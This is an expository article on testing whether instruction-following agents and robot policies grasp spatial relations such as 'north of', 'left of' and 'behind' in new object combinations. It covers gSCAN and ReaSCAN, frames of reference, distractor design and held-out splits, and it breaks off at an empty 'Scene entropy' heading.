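# Testing whether instruction-following agents apply spatial relations such as "left of" and "behind" to new object combinations

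## What the test asks of an agent

An instruction-following agent is a computer program, sometimes one that controls a robot, that receives a command in words and a picture or description of its surroundings, then responds with actions. Many commands identify an object by its position relative to another, such as "the cup behind the kettle" or "the block left of the red ball." Researchers test whether an agent has learned what these relation words mean by giving it familiar relations and objects in combinations that its training did not include. The combinations must be new because an agent can carry out thousands of familiar commands correctly without having learned the relation.

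### One small grid

A toy world can illustrate most of the ideas. The one below follows the format of gSCAN, a benchmark (a public set of training data and test items) that Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*. The world is a six-by-six grid viewed from above, with north at the top. Rows are numbered from the top and columns from the left, starting at zero.

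| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | | agent, facing east | | | | |
| **1** | | | | | | |
| **2** | | | | blue square A | | |
| **3** | | | blue square B | red circle | | |
| **4** | | | | | | |
| **5** | | | | | | |

The command is "walk to the blue square north of the red circle". The blue square is the target object, which the agent must find. The red circle is the reference object, which the command uses to locate the target, and "north of" is the relation between them. In this grid, "north of" means "in the next cell up", so the answer is square A. The two squares have the same colour, shape and size and differ only in position. The letters are only labels for the reader. Square B is a distractor, an object that an agent may wrongly choose if it ignores part of the instruction.

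The original gSCAN commands describe a target only by its own size, colour and shape. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) added relations between objects, with phrases such as "a blue square north of a red circle", and put lookalikes of the target into the scenes. Relations also make word order matter. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *ReaSCAN*, a harder successor to gSCAN, that one can scramble the words of a gSCAN command and still recover the only object it could mean. Swapping "blue square" and "red circle" in the phrase above, however, changes the target to a red circle north of a blue square.

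The agent receives the words of the command and, instead of an image of the grid, a list of 16 numbers for each cell, each either 0 or 1. Four of the numbers encode size, four colour, three shape, one the agent's presence and four its heading. The cell with the red circle holds three ones and thirteen zeros, and an empty cell holds only zeros. This format removes most of the difficulty of seeing, so an agent's failure can't be attributed to poor image quality.

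Its output is a string of symbols from a list of six: walk, push, pull, stay, turn left and turn right. In gSCAN's demonstrations of plain walking commands the agent goes along its row first and then along the column, so the expected answer here is

*walk, walk, turn right, walk, walk.*

If an agent faces east and its target is two cells due north, the correct action sequence is *turn left, walk, walk*. Real records look similar. In one from *Reason SCAN*, the code repository for ReaSCAN (Wu, Kreiss and colleagues, 2021), the agent is at row 5, column 3, facing east, and the target is at row 3, column 1. The answer begins *turn left, turn left, walk, walk, turn right, walk, walk*, and then the agent pushes the object, as the command requires.

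Ruis and colleagues trained neural networks on more than 300,000 such demonstrations and scored them by exact match. Under this measure, an answer is correct only if the whole sequence equals the expected one. On test items that resembled the training data, their standard network got 97.69% right.

### Grounding and new combinations

That figure is hard to interpret without two concepts, grounding and compositional generalization. Grounding is the link between a word and the things or arrangements in the world that it describes. "Circle" is linked to a shape, and "north of" to an arrangement of any two things. Compositional generalization means correctly handling new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. For example, someone who can find the square north of the circle and can recognize a cylinder can find the square north of the cylinder without another lesson.

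Researchers studied new combinations before they studied grounding. gSCAN takes its name from SCAN, a text-only data set with no world to act in, which Lake and Baroni (2017) described in *Generalization without Systematicity*. SCAN has 13 words, which combine into 20,910 commands. "Jump left" always translates into a left turn followed by a jump, and "jump thrice" into three jumps. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest. The best network got 99.8% of the test commands right.

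The test commands in that experiment were new only as wholes. "Jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" did not occur in training, but each half occurred there 83 times, paired with other phrases. Lake and Baroni therefore divided the commands differently. They trained a network on "jump" by itself and on every composed command for the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left", then tested it on "jump twice" and other composed commands with "jump". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a later study of how neural networks generalize, reports almost perfect accuracy on the random division and very poor performance when the test required composing words learned in isolation. The two tests used the same language and kind of network but differed in which commands the experimenters kept out of training. A test set built from combinations deliberately kept out of training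 is called a held-out split.

SCAN can't test grounding, because its networks only turn one string of symbols into another. The grid adds grounding, since the same ten-word command may require a different square and a different path when the red circle moves.

*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) observes that "combinatorial generalization" has no agreed definition and that some writers use it interchangeably with "compositional generalization." It distinguishes two cases that are easily confused. In the first, the structure of a scene stays the same but the features of its objects change. In the second, the set of objects and relations changes, as when an agent goes from stacks of two blocks to stacks of three. Tests of spatial relations are mostly close to the first case, because they always have one target, one relation and one reference object, and only the combination of words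 filling those places is new.

### Three things an agent may have learned

Suppose that in training the running command came only with a grid that lacked square B but otherwise matched the table, and that the agent learned to produce the right five symbols every time. At least three different rules would give that result.

The agent may have learned the relation, in which case it finds the red circle, looks at the cell to the north, and goes to the blue square there.

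The agent may have learned to associate the whole command with a fixed cell, such as row 2, column 3. It would then walk to that cell even if the circle were removed from the grid.

The agent may instead use only the object words. If the scene contains one blue square, "blue square" is enough to identify the target, and the rest of the command is redundant. An agent that ignores the relation word in this way follows a relation-blind policy (a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions).

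On the training grid the three rules agree down to the last symbol, so running more trials on that grid can't separate them, however many trials there are. They come apart when the scene or the sentence changes:

| Scene and command | Relation | Fixed place | Object words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training grid, square B absent | A | A | A |
| Square B added | A | A | A or B, by chance |
| Square B added, red circle moved to the cell below B | B | A | A or B, by chance |
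| Green cylinder below B, command "walk to the blue square north of the green cylinder" | B | no stored place | A or B, by chance |

The row above the last already distinguishes all three, but the last row is needed to detect a more capable version of the fixed-place rule. An agent trained on many layouts might learn a separate rule for each whole phrase. It would handle "north of the red circle" and "north of the yellow square" correctly wherever those objects stood, but it would have learned nothing common to the two phrases that it could apply to a green cylinder. Moving the objects won't expose this agent; that requires a phrase whose words all occurred in training but never together. A thorough test therefore needs to change both the layout, which pairs a sentence with a scene in a new way, and the phrase, which pairs a relation with an object in a new way.

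There is good evidence that trained agents learn the unwanted rules. The clearest recent cases come from vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained such models on a simulated table with commands like "pick up the block to the right of the red ball". Within a given layout, the objects shifted by only a centimetre or two between demonstrations, much as in the imaginary training set above. The test then swapped the red ball with the green one and kept the same command. A model that had tied the phrase to a spot on the table would still reach for that spot. The model π0 scored 98.2% for choosing the right object and place in the familiar layout, but 0.0% after objects changed places. Guessing among the blocks should have produced some correct choices, so the score of zero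 suggests that π0 had learned a fixed location. Its successor, π0.5, fell from 99.1% to 45.5%, which suggests that it relied on fixed locations less than π0 did.

The same thing happens when the instruction contains no relation word. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) tested a small vision-language-action model on grasping one of five objects on a table divided into five regions. Each object appeared in three of the regions during training and in the other two only at test time. The success rate was 44% on the familiar pairings and 0% on the held-out ones, even though training had included every object and every region.

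Wu and colleagues counted how many words an agent needs to identify the target in one of gSCAN's tests, which checks whether an agent can combine "yellow" with "square". Only 62.7% of the items require both words. In another 25.2%, the colour is enough because nothing else in the scene is yellow. These words describe the object itself, but an agent also doesn't need a relation word such as "left of" whenever no other object in the scene looks like the target.

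Agents have nevertheless applied known relations to new objects in at least one case. *BURGER* (2026), a benchmark in which robot policies make drawings, trained VLAs on prompts such as "draw A on the left of B" and found that they produced correct left-right and over-under arrangements for pairs of objects absent from training. The task is somewhat different, because the relation word specifies where a drawing goes and doesn't have to single out one of two identical objects.

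A person who writes "north of the red circle" has the spatial relation in mind, but training only compares the agent's actions with the demonstrated ones. Since all three rules yield the demonstrated actions, this comparison gives no reason to prefer the intended rule. A high score on familiar data is therefore weak evidence about which concept the agent has. An agent can also act skillfully while misunderstanding a command. On the held-out pairings, the model that Emukpere and colleagues tested still picked up some object in 31% of trials, but it never finished a trial holding the one it had been told to grasp. A robot's owner may find this kind of error harder to notice than a robot that stops at an unfamiliar command.

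### The order of work

Building a test that distinguishes the three rules takes six steps. The order matters because a mistake in an early step spoils the later ones.

Before running the agent, the tester takes three steps. The first is to define the relation. "North" is clear on a map, but "left of" and "behind" depend on whose viewpoint is used, and no answer can be counted as wrong until the tester chooses a viewpoint or finds out which one the agent uses. Second, the tester makes the relation necessary to the task, which is the purpose of square B in the running example. Third, the tester chooses which combinations to hold out, making sure that every word in them still appears often in training in other combinations. Otherwise, a failure may only mean that the agent never learned the word "cylinder".

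Scoring needs a chance baseline as well as a maximum. With two identical squares, an agent that ignores the relation word but navigates without error succeeds half the time, so a score of 50% on this grid is no evidence that the agent used the word.

The last step is to locate the fault. *Think before you act* (Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt, 2020) splits the gSCAN task into identifying the target and navigating to it, and an agent can fail at either. For example, two wrong answers to the running command both score zero on exact match. *Walk, turn right, walk, walk, walk* leads to square B, so the agent navigated well but to the wrong square. *Walk, walk, turn right, walk* ends one cell short of square A, so the agent probably had the right square and miscounted its steps.

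## What "left of" and "behind" mean under different frames of reference

The tester has to define the relation first because the same phrase can correctly refer to different objects in one scene. Suppose an agent stands at (0,0) and faces north. Coordinates give metres east, then metres north. A chair stands at (0,3) and faces west, with three identical balls around it at (−1,3), (0,2) and (1,3). A person stands beyond the chair at (0,6), facing south toward the agent, and says, "Bring me the ball left of the chair."

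The agent has west on its left, so from its position the phrase means the ball at (−1,3). Someone sitting in the chair would face west and have south on their left, so from the chair the phrase means the ball at (0,2). The speaker has east on the left and may well mean the ball at (1,3). All three answers apply "left" correctly, but each uses a different frame of reference, the set of axes that determines which direction counts as left, right, front or behind. If the tester has marked only the first ball as correct, an agent that consistently follows the speaker's view will fail every such item, and its score will look like that of an agent that doesn't know the word.

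### Intrinsic, relative and absolute frames

Most later work uses a classification by the linguist Stephen Levinson, whose *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question* (1996) distinguishes three frames by their coordinate systems.

An intrinsic frame takes its axes from the reference object itself, as in "the ball at the chair's left". The relation involves only the target and the reference object. The reference object must have named sides, and languages differ in how they assign those names. In English, the front of a television is the side people watch, and the front of a car is the side that leads when it drives. Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, names an object's sides mostly by shape rather than use.

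A relative frame adds a viewpoint, so the relation involves a target, a reference object and a viewer. The viewer is usually the speaker but can be anyone, as in "left of the chair from Bill's point of view". In the chair scene, the agent's reading and the speaker's reading are both relative and differ only in the viewer.

An absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as north and south. "The ball west of the chair" refers to the same ball for everyone in the room, whichever way they or the chair are facing. The phrase "north of" in the gSCAN example is absolute, so it has only one reading on the grid.

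You can't always tell a phrase's frame of reference from its wording. Levinson classifies "the ball is in front of me" as intrinsic, because the speaker is the reference object and the phrase relies on the speaker's own front. "On your left" is also intrinsic in BabyAI, a grid world where such terms depend on the agent's own position. "The ball is in front of the tree" is relative, because a tree has no front of its own and the phrase depends on the viewer's position.

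The frames also behave differently when something in the scene turns, and Levinson used this to tell them apart:

| Change to the scene | "At the chair's left" (intrinsic) | "Left of the chair, from here" (relative) | "West of the chair" (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer walks round to the other side | still true | no longer true | still true |
| Chair turns on the spot | no longer true | still true | still true |
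| Chair and ball turn together, as if on a tray | still true | no longer true | no longer true |

Labels made in one frame generally don't convert into another. From "the ball is at the chair's left," readers can't tell whether the ball is west of the chair, or left of it for the agent, without a record of which way the chair faces and where the agent stands. Researchers therefore can't change the intended reading later if the data set stores object positions but not headings.

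### "Egocentric" and "allocentric"

AI papers more often use a two-way division between egocentric readings, which take directions from the agent's own body or viewpoint, and allocentric readings, which take them from something else. Levinson pairs relative with egocentric, and both intrinsic and absolute with allocentric. This pairing works only in typical cases, because "egocentric" describes whose axes are used, while Levinson's terms describe how the axes work. In the chair scene, the speaker's reading is relative but allocentric for the agent. "On your left", said to the agent, is intrinsic but egocentric.

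Researchers also disagree about what "allocentric" covers. Li and Gleitman (2002), in *Turning the tables*, applied it to any landmark or coordinate system outside the observer, and warned that some investigators reserved it for a conversation partner's viewpoint. Usage also varies in AI papers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AlloEgo-VLM*, use the word for the reference object's own axes. In their example, a sofa faces the observer, so a plant on the observer's left is on the sofa's right. Other AI papers use it for another person's viewpoint or for world-centred coordinates. In the chair scene, the "allocentric" answer to "left of the chair" would be the ball at (0,2) for Chen and colleagues, but the ball at (1,3) for someone who means the speaker's viewpoint. Two "allocentric accuracy" scores are comparable only if both papers based the axes on the same kind of reference, whether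 an object, a person or the world.

### A formula for "left of"

Let **t** be the position of the target, **r** the position of the reference object, and **l** an arrow of length one that points left in the chosen frame. Then "left of" holds when

(**t** − **r**) · **l** > 0.

The difference **t** − **r** is the step from the reference object to the target. Its dot product with **l** multiplies the first coordinates together and the second coordinates together, then adds the results, which gives how far the step goes to the left. The vector **l** is the direction in which the viewer or object faces, turned a quarter turn anticlockwise, so a heading of (a, b) gives **l** = (−b, a). The agent faces north, (0, 1), so its left is (−1, 0).

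| Axes taken from | Left arrow **l** | Ball at (−1,3) | Ball at (0,2) | Ball at (1,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, facing north | (−1,0) | **1** | 0 | −1 |
| Chair, facing west | (0,−1) | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Speaker, facing south | (1,0) | −1 | 0 | **1** |

Each row has exactly one positive number, so each reading selects exactly one ball. The frame enters the calculation only through **l**.

The formula also shows which inferences are safe. In an absolute frame, or a relative one with a fixed viewer, **l** is the same for every reference object. If A is left of B, then B is right of A, and if B is also left of C, then A is left of C, because the two steps add up. In an intrinsic frame, **l** turns with each reference object. A ball may be to the chair's left, but the chair is not to the ball's right, because a ball has no left or right side of its own. A program that generates extra test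 sentences by swapping the two objects and replacing "left" with "right" will therefore produce wrong labels if the intended reading is intrinsic. Chaining relations can also fail in a grid where "north of" means only the next cell up, because two steps north end two cells away.

The chair scene separates the three readings, but it doesn't exclude every other rule. An agent that always treats west as left would also choose the ball at (−1,3), because the agent faces north. Only a scene in which the agent faces another way can distinguish that rule from the reading based on the agent's viewpoint.

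Even within the agent's own view, "left" can have two meanings because, as Levinson notes, the viewer's axes may follow the body or the gaze. Suppose the agent still faces north from (0,0), but the chair is now at (3,3), with a ball directly north of it at (3,4). If the axes follow the body, left is due west and the formula gives zero, so the ball is not left of the chair. If they follow the agent's gaze north-east to the chair, left is north-west and the formula gives about 0.71, so the ball is left of the chair. The agent's camera image matches the second answer, because the ball is farther ahead and appears closer to the middle of the image than the chair does. A tester who computes labels from the simulator's floor plan may therefore mark an agent wrong for correctly describing what its camera shows. Keeping the reference object near the centre of view avoids this conflict.

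### How far to the side still counts as left

The condition "above zero" accepts half of the floor. For the agent in the chair scene, a ball at (−0.01,2) would count as left of the chair, although it lies one centimetre to the left and a full metre nearer the agent. No one would describe it that way, and a measuring error of two centimetres could reverse the label. The usual remedy is an angle limit. If α is the largest permitted deviation from straight left, the condition becomes

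(**t** − **r**) · **l** > |**t** − **r**| cos α,

where |**t** − **r**| is the distance between the two objects. A limit of 90° gives back the half-plane. A limit of 45° leaves a wedge, or cone, that covers a quarter of the floor and excludes the ball at (−0.01,2), whose deviation is more than 89°.

The two rules differ most along the diagonals. With half-planes, a ball at (−1,2) is both left of the chair and in front of it from the agent's side. With 45° cones, the ball lies on the boundary, so neither description applies under the strict formula. According to Levinson, English speakers can combine "in front" and "to the left" when they describe a scene from a viewpoint, but combining them makes no sense for a truck's own sides. In some languages, each compass term covers a quarter of the horizon, while in others the terms on one axis appear to cover about 45° each and those on the other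 about 135°.

People's ratings of how well "left of" or "above" fits a picture fall gradually as the target moves away from the ideal direction. Logan and Sadler proposed in 1996 that each relation has a spatial template, a map of better and worse positions that a listener centres on the reference object and lines up with the chosen frame. Regier and Carlson (2001), in *Grounding spatial language in perception*, turned this idea into a calculation, the attentional vector-sum model. The model adds up arrows drawn to the target from points all over the reference object, giving more weight to points that receive more attention, and the direction of the sum predicts the rating. In seven experiments, its predictions matched people's ratings of spatial terms across a range of arrangements. Using many points instead of only the centre matters when the reference object is large. If a lamp hangs over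 one end of a long sofa, an arrow from the sofa's centre slants well away from the vertical, though most people would say that the lamp is above the sofa.

Tests of AI models have used both sharp and graded regions. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the half-plane rule to decide whether a yes-or-no answer is correct. It also compares the model's confidence with a curve that follows the cosine of the deviation angle. That cosine, which is the left side of the formula divided by the distance between the objects, is 1 directly to the left, 0.71 at 45° and 0 at 90°.

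A test that scores each trial as right or wrong is simplest when all three kinds of region give the same answer on every trial. They do if the target lies within about 20° of the ideal direction and every distractor lies well outside the half-plane. Targets near a diagonal can show where an agent draws its boundary, but they shouldn't count toward the score for whether it knows the relation.

### "In front of" and "behind" for things without a front

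A football has no front, so "in front of the football" makes sense only if speakers assign it one from a viewer's perspective. Suppose a football replaces the chair at (0,3), with one candidate ball at (0,2), on the side nearer the agent, and the other at (0,4), on the far side. Speakers can project the agent's axes onto the football in three ways.

Most English speakers use reflection. They reverse the viewer's front-back axis, so the football's front faces the viewer, but keep left and right the same. The ball in front is then the near one, at (0,2). Under translation, the viewer's axes move to the football unchanged, so its front faces away from the viewer and the ball in front is the far one, at (0,4). Studies since the 1970s have reported this usage for Hausa, a West African language. A Hausa sentence that translates word for word as "the cat is in front of the tree" describes what English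 speakers call a cat behind a tree. The third way, rotation, turns the axes through 180°, so the front faces the viewer, as in reflection, but left and right also change places. Levinson reports this for Tamil, in which "on the left side of the tree" can refer to the viewer's right.

In the formula, if **f** is the direction the viewer faces, "in front of" uses the arrow −**f** under reflection and rotation and **f** under translation. "Left of" uses **l** under reflection and translation and −**l** under rotation. Rotation makes the chair scene slightly harder to interpret, because an agent that chooses the ball at (1,3) may be taking the speaker's view or rotating its own.

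These conventions are tendencies, even within one language. Beller, Singmann and colleagues (2015), in *Turn around to have a look?*, gave questionnaires to more than 450 speakers of four languages. Each drawing showed an observer and two objects from above, and participants chose one of eight phrases, such as "in front of" or "behind and to the left of", to describe the arrangement from the observer's position. For reference objects without a front, the answers divided as follows:

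| Language | Near side is "in front" (reflection) | Far side is "in front" (translation) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 79.7% | 8.7% |
| US English | 63.6% | 24.6% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 20.8% | 41.7% |
| Tongan | 11.5% | 54.8% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because some answers fitted other patterns and because each percentage comes only from drawings where that reading is unambiguous. About a quarter of the American answers followed the convention that textbooks associate with Hausa. An English-language test that accepts only the near ball therefore marks answers wrong for not following the majority usage. Training text from many languages probably includes both conventions.

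Half of the participants described objects behind the observer's back. In all four languages, the most common pattern called the nearer object "in front" and the farther one "behind", and kept the left and right of the unturned body. For reference objects without a front, this pattern accounted for 54.9% of answers in Tongan and 87.4% in US English, with the other two languages in between. The answers didn't fit the idea that people turn round in their minds and then describe the scene as usual. A robot given a command about things behind it will usually turn to look, which reverses its left and right. The tester must therefore decide whether to set the axes by the robot's heading when it received the command or by its current heading.

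An object behind another is often partly hidden by it and usually appears higher in the picture. Levinson notes that languages differ in how much these visual cues matter. An agent trained on camera images could learn that "behind" means "partly hidden" instead of "on the far side". Placing the camera high enough to show both objects in full removes the first cue, but the farther object still appears higher in the picture.

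### Evidence from people

In *Reference Frame Activation during Spatial Term Assignment*, Carlson-Radvansky and Irwin tested whether people use one frame of reference or have several active at once when they judge whether "above" applies. For an upright person looking at an upright object, gravity, the object's own top and the viewer's head all define the same direction as up. If the object is tipped or the viewer lies down, these frames conflict. The results favoured several frames being active at once. In an earlier 1993 study, people's use of "above" depended on how many of the frames it fitted. Scenes in which the frames conflict are thus harder for people than scenes in which they agree, and a test that mixes the two without labelling them averages over two levels of difficulty.

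Several studies, including Michael Schober's experiments on spatial descriptions in conversation, found that people use a reference object's own axes more, and a viewer's less, when the object has a front. The size of the effect depends on the language. When Beller and colleagues drew reference objects with a front, clearly intrinsic answers made up 1.8% of the German responses, 6.3% of the American ones and about 17% of the Chinese and Tongan ones. These participants worked alone on paper, but a robot's user is in a conversation, where the frame could also be based on the listener's position.

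Languages differ in which frames of reference they use, as well as in whether they use reflection or translation. Majid, Bowerman and colleagues, in *Can language restructure cognition?*, tabulated the frames that speakers of 20 languages use for small objects on a table. Dutch, English and Japanese speakers prefer the relative frame. Speakers of Mopan, in Belize, prefer the intrinsic frame and say that a fork is "at the nose of the spoon". Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, has only the absolute frame, so its speakers may warn someone of an ant on their "south leg". Children learn the relative frame late, so it is not an easy default that other languages have given up. Those learning English and three other European and Near Eastern languages start to use "in front of" from a viewpoint at about five, a year or so after they start to use it intrinsically, and master "left" and "right"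 between objects only at 11 or 12. Tzeltal children use absolute terms in explicitly relational ways by three and a half.

Levinson and co-workers then tested whether these habits extend to tasks without words. In one, participants memorized a row of three toy animals on a table, waited about 45 seconds, turned 180° to face a second table and rebuilt the row "exactly as it was". Someone who remembers that the animals faced right will make them face right again, while someone who remembers that they faced north will make them face left. Of 37 Dutch participants, 95% used the body-based solution on at least four of five trials. Of 27 Tzeltal speakers, whose language has no words for "to the left of the tree", 75% used the compass-based one.

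Li and Gleitman objected that the groups differed in more than language. The Tzeltal speakers had done the task outdoors on a hillside beside a large house, and the Dutch speakers had done it in a laboratory. Li and Gleitman repeated the task with American students. In a separate description task, eight students from the same university had used relative phrases 82% of the time and had never used absolute ones. Ten students in a room with the blinds down mostly gave the body-based answer. With the blinds up (ten students) or outdoors on the campus (20 students), roughly half gave the compass-based answer, although the difference for the blinds alone fell just short of statistical significance. In a further experiment, a small toy pair of kissing ducks stood at the end of each table. Twenty students behaved like the Dutch group when the second pair was on the same side of their body as the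 first, and another 20 behaved like the Tzeltal group when it was on the same compass side.

Levinson and others replied in the same year, in *Returning the tables*, that the objection conflated two frames. A student can solve the duck version by remembering that the animals walk toward the ducks, which requires neither a compass direction nor a sense of left. This seems right about the ducks, but it explains the effect of the blinds and the campus less easily. Majid and colleagues add that the link between language and memory persisted in experiments that controlled the surroundings, and that speakers of Yukatek, a language of rural Mexico, give body-based answers. They concede that, among the ten communities tested, urban groups tended toward the relative frame and rural groups toward the absolute one.

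The American results matter to a tester whether language or environment causes the difference, because they suggest that a window or a toy at the edge of the table may change which answer people consider right. If human answers are the standard for an ambiguous phrase, they should come from people who see the same scene as the agent, including the same landmarks.

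## Making the relation word necessary to the task

In the running example, "north of" matters only because the grid contains square B. If only some of a test's scenes contain such a lookalike, an agent can score well while ignoring the relation. Suppose that 60% of the scenes contain one object that fits the target's description and 40% contain two. A relation-blind policy that navigates without error always succeeds in the first group and succeeds half the time in the second, so it scores

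0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8, or 80%.

More generally, if a share *p*ₖ of the scenes contains *k* matching objects, the floor is *p*₁ + *p*₂/2 + *p*₃/3 and so on. An agent that never fails in the one-target scenes can score 84% on this test while getting only 60% in the two-target scenes, where guessing gives 50%. Testers should report results for the two-target scenes separately or, better, use only those scenes.

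*CLEVR* (2016), a set of questions about rendered pictures of simple solids, names two ways a question can go wrong. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" is degenerate if the scene contains only one cube, because the sphere is then irrelevant, and ill-posed if several cubes lie to the right. Descriptions of real photographs often have a similar weakness. *Words aren't enough, their order matters* (2020) shuffled the words of the descriptions in RefCOCOg, a benchmark for finding a described object in a photograph. People still chose the correct object 83.7% of the time, while guessing would have been correct less than 50% of the time. Most of those items therefore can't show whether a model knows which object is the target and which is the reference object.

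### Which distractors a scene needs

The relation word is necessary only if the grid contains at least two target-like objects. With only squares A and B, an agent could still find the right square in the running grid by several shortcuts. It could ignore "red circle" and look for a blue square with any object below it, because nothing lies below square B. It could take "north of the red circle" to mean "northernmost", because square A is in a higher row than B. It could also ignore word order, because no red circle lies north of a blue square.

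The next grid closes these gaps for the command "walk to the blue square north of a red circle". As before, "north of" means "in the next cell up", and the target is square A.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | | agent | | | | |
| **1** | | | | | | blue square B |
| **2** | | | | blue square A | | green circle |
| **3** | | blue square C | | red circle | | |
| **4** | | red cylinder | | | | red circle |
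| **5** | | | | | | blue square D |

Squares B and C each have a reference-like object below them, one with the wrong colour and one with the wrong shape. In the pair at the bottom right, target and reference object have swapped roles. Each way of misreading the command now has a cost:

| What the agent ignores | Objects it may choose | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | 100% |
| "Red" | A, B | 50% |
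| "Circle" | A, C | 50% |
| The direction, reading "north of" as "next to" | A, D | 50% |
| Word order | A, the red circle above D | 50% |
| The relation and the reference object | A, B, C, D | 25% |
| The reference object, reading "north of" as "northernmost" | B | 0% |

The scene still doesn't require the word "blue", because every square is blue. Making the word necessary would take a square of another colour north of a third red circle, and such additions soon fill the grid. But the same eight objects allow four more commands, each with a different correct answer: the blue square north of a green circle (B), north of a red cylinder (C) or south of a red circle (D), and the red circle north of a blue square. If the tester uses all five commands equally often, an agent that looks only at the grid can't be right more than one time in five.

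Role swaps cause a different problem when the robot must create the relation instead of finding it. Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026), in *Same Goal, Different Words*, gave 12 placement goals, such as a cube behind a bowl, to three world-action models, which are robot policies that predict future observations along with their actions. In one run the cube ended up behind the bowl because the robot had moved the bowl, and the scoring rule counted this as a success. Three of the goals were already true at the start, so a robot that did nothing could have met them. Success also depended on which object the sentence described. The models succeeded in 20 of 24 runs when told to move a mustard bottle so that it was to the right of a raisin box, but in only two when told to move the bottle so that the box was to its left. A placement test should therefore start with the relation false, record which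 object moved, and include both wordings.

A program that generates scenes can discard those in which the relation isn't needed to find the target. It deletes the relation from the command, lists the objects that still fit, and discards the scene if only the target remains. *CLEVR_HYP* (2021), which asks about a picture after an imagined action, similarly rejects any question whose answer would be the same without the action. The program must also confirm that the full command fits exactly one object, and this check can fail. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) generated 150 relation questions from CLEVR's records of object positions and filtered out ambiguous ones, but a later audit rejected 94 of the 150. In 70, the description fitted more than one object, and the other 24 had more than one correct answer.

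### ReaSCAN

Wu and colleagues built ReaSCAN in 2021 because they had concluded that an agent could solve gSCAN without compositional interpretation, which means working out a command's meaning from its parts and their arrangement. They pointed out that word order is irrelevant in gSCAN, that the "yellow square" test contains redundant words, and that only 62.5% of the items in a companion test on red squares require both colour and shape.

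Wu and colleagues also objected to gSCAN's scenes. Its generator lists every kind of object that the command doesn't describe and adds a random half of them. "The circle" therefore gets one distractor and a longer description gets many, so the odds of a lucky guess depend on the length of the phrase. They added that the other objects can change places without affecting the correct action sequence, so an agent needs to locate only the target. These observations establish that shortcuts would work in gSCAN, but not that any particular network used them.

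ReaSCAN adds relative clauses, as in "push the green cylinder that is in the same column as a red square". A command has no clause, one clause, or two joined by "and". The clauses use six relations: same row, same column, same colour, same shape, same size, and inside a box. The generator drops commands that have a shorter equivalent, such as one that describes a square as "in the same color as the red circle" when it could say "red square".

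The first five relations are symmetric, so if the cylinder is in the square's column, the square is also in the cylinder's column. ReaSCAN can therefore test whether an agent connects two objects and goes to the right one, but an agent with no notion of left or north could still choose every target correctly. The spatial relations that Qiu and colleagues added to gSCAN are directional.

Each world contains up to 16 objects, with distractors of four types:

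| Type | How the generator makes it | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute-based | Changes one size, colour or shape word and adds an object that fits the altered command | Ignoring that word |
| Isomorphism-based | Swaps the descriptions of two objects in the command and adds what the new command would refer to | Ignoring word order |
| Relation-based | Adds objects that satisfy only part of the relational description | Ignoring a clause |
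| Random | Draws a size, colour and shape at random when another type can't be used | None in particular |

Covering every possible misreading of a two-clause command could take more than 600 distractors, but the grid has only 36 cells, so the generator includes only a sample of the possible distractors. Relation-based distractors appear in almost all worlds whose command has a clause, while attribute-based ones appear in about 60% of the two-clause worlds. ReaSCAN therefore makes the clauses necessary more reliably than the individual colour or shape words. To check that the target is unique, the program turns the world into a graph, with objects as points and their relations as links, and searches it for the smaller graph that represents the command. It keeps the world only if it finds a single target.

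Wu and colleagues trained two networks. The M-LSTM, adapted from the gSCAN baseline, processes the grid much like an image and the command as a string of words. The GCN-LSTM, the best model on gSCAN at the time, represents the objects as points in a graph and passes information between them. On two-clause commands with no systematic difference between training and test, the M-LSTM scored 52.77%. When the researchers regenerated the data with only random distractors, it scored 89.81%. The GCN-LSTM's score rose by about one point, from 96.85% to 97.97%. Poorly chosen distractors can therefore hide a large difference between two models. But the training scenes changed along with the test scenes, so some of the M-LSTM's 37-point gap may exist because the original data was harder to learn from, not because shortcuts stopped working.

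The held-out splits gave these exact-match scores in 2021:

| Split | Held out of training | M-LSTM | GCN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random test, all command types | Nothing systematic | 79.04% | 98.96% |
| A1 | The phrase "yellow square" | 50.36% | 92.25% |
| A2 | Red squares as targets | 14.65% | 42.05% |
| A3 | The phrase "small cylinder" | 50.98% | 87.46% |
| B1 | Certain pairs of objects in one command | 52.17% | 69.74% |
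| B2 | "Same size as" together with "inside of" | 39.41% | 52.80% |
| C1 | A third clause joined by "and" | 49.68% | 57.01% |
| C2 | A clause nested inside another | 25.74% | 22.07% |

B1 comes closest to testing known relations with new pairings of objects, and the better model, the GCN-LSTM, lost 29 points there. It handled new colour and size phrases fairly well, except for the red squares of A2, so its trouble was mostly with new combinations of whole objects, relations and clauses. Wu and colleagues also reported a baseline of about 0.1%, but it comes from choosing actions at random. A policy that ignored the relation but walked correctly to a plausible object would score far higher, and ReaSCAN doesn't report a score for one.

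C2 is hard for the wrong reason, because it tests a distinction that is missing from the training data. It replaces the "and" between two clauses with "that is", so that the second clause describes the reference object instead of the target. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, pointed out that nothing in the training data separates the two connectors. Their transformer, which did much better than the 2021 models on most of the other splits, treated the second "that is" as "and". Its answers to 93% of the C2 items stayed the same after they replaced the second "that is" with "and". When training included nested clauses and the test nested them one level deeper, the same kind of model scored 85.6%.

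### Scene entropy

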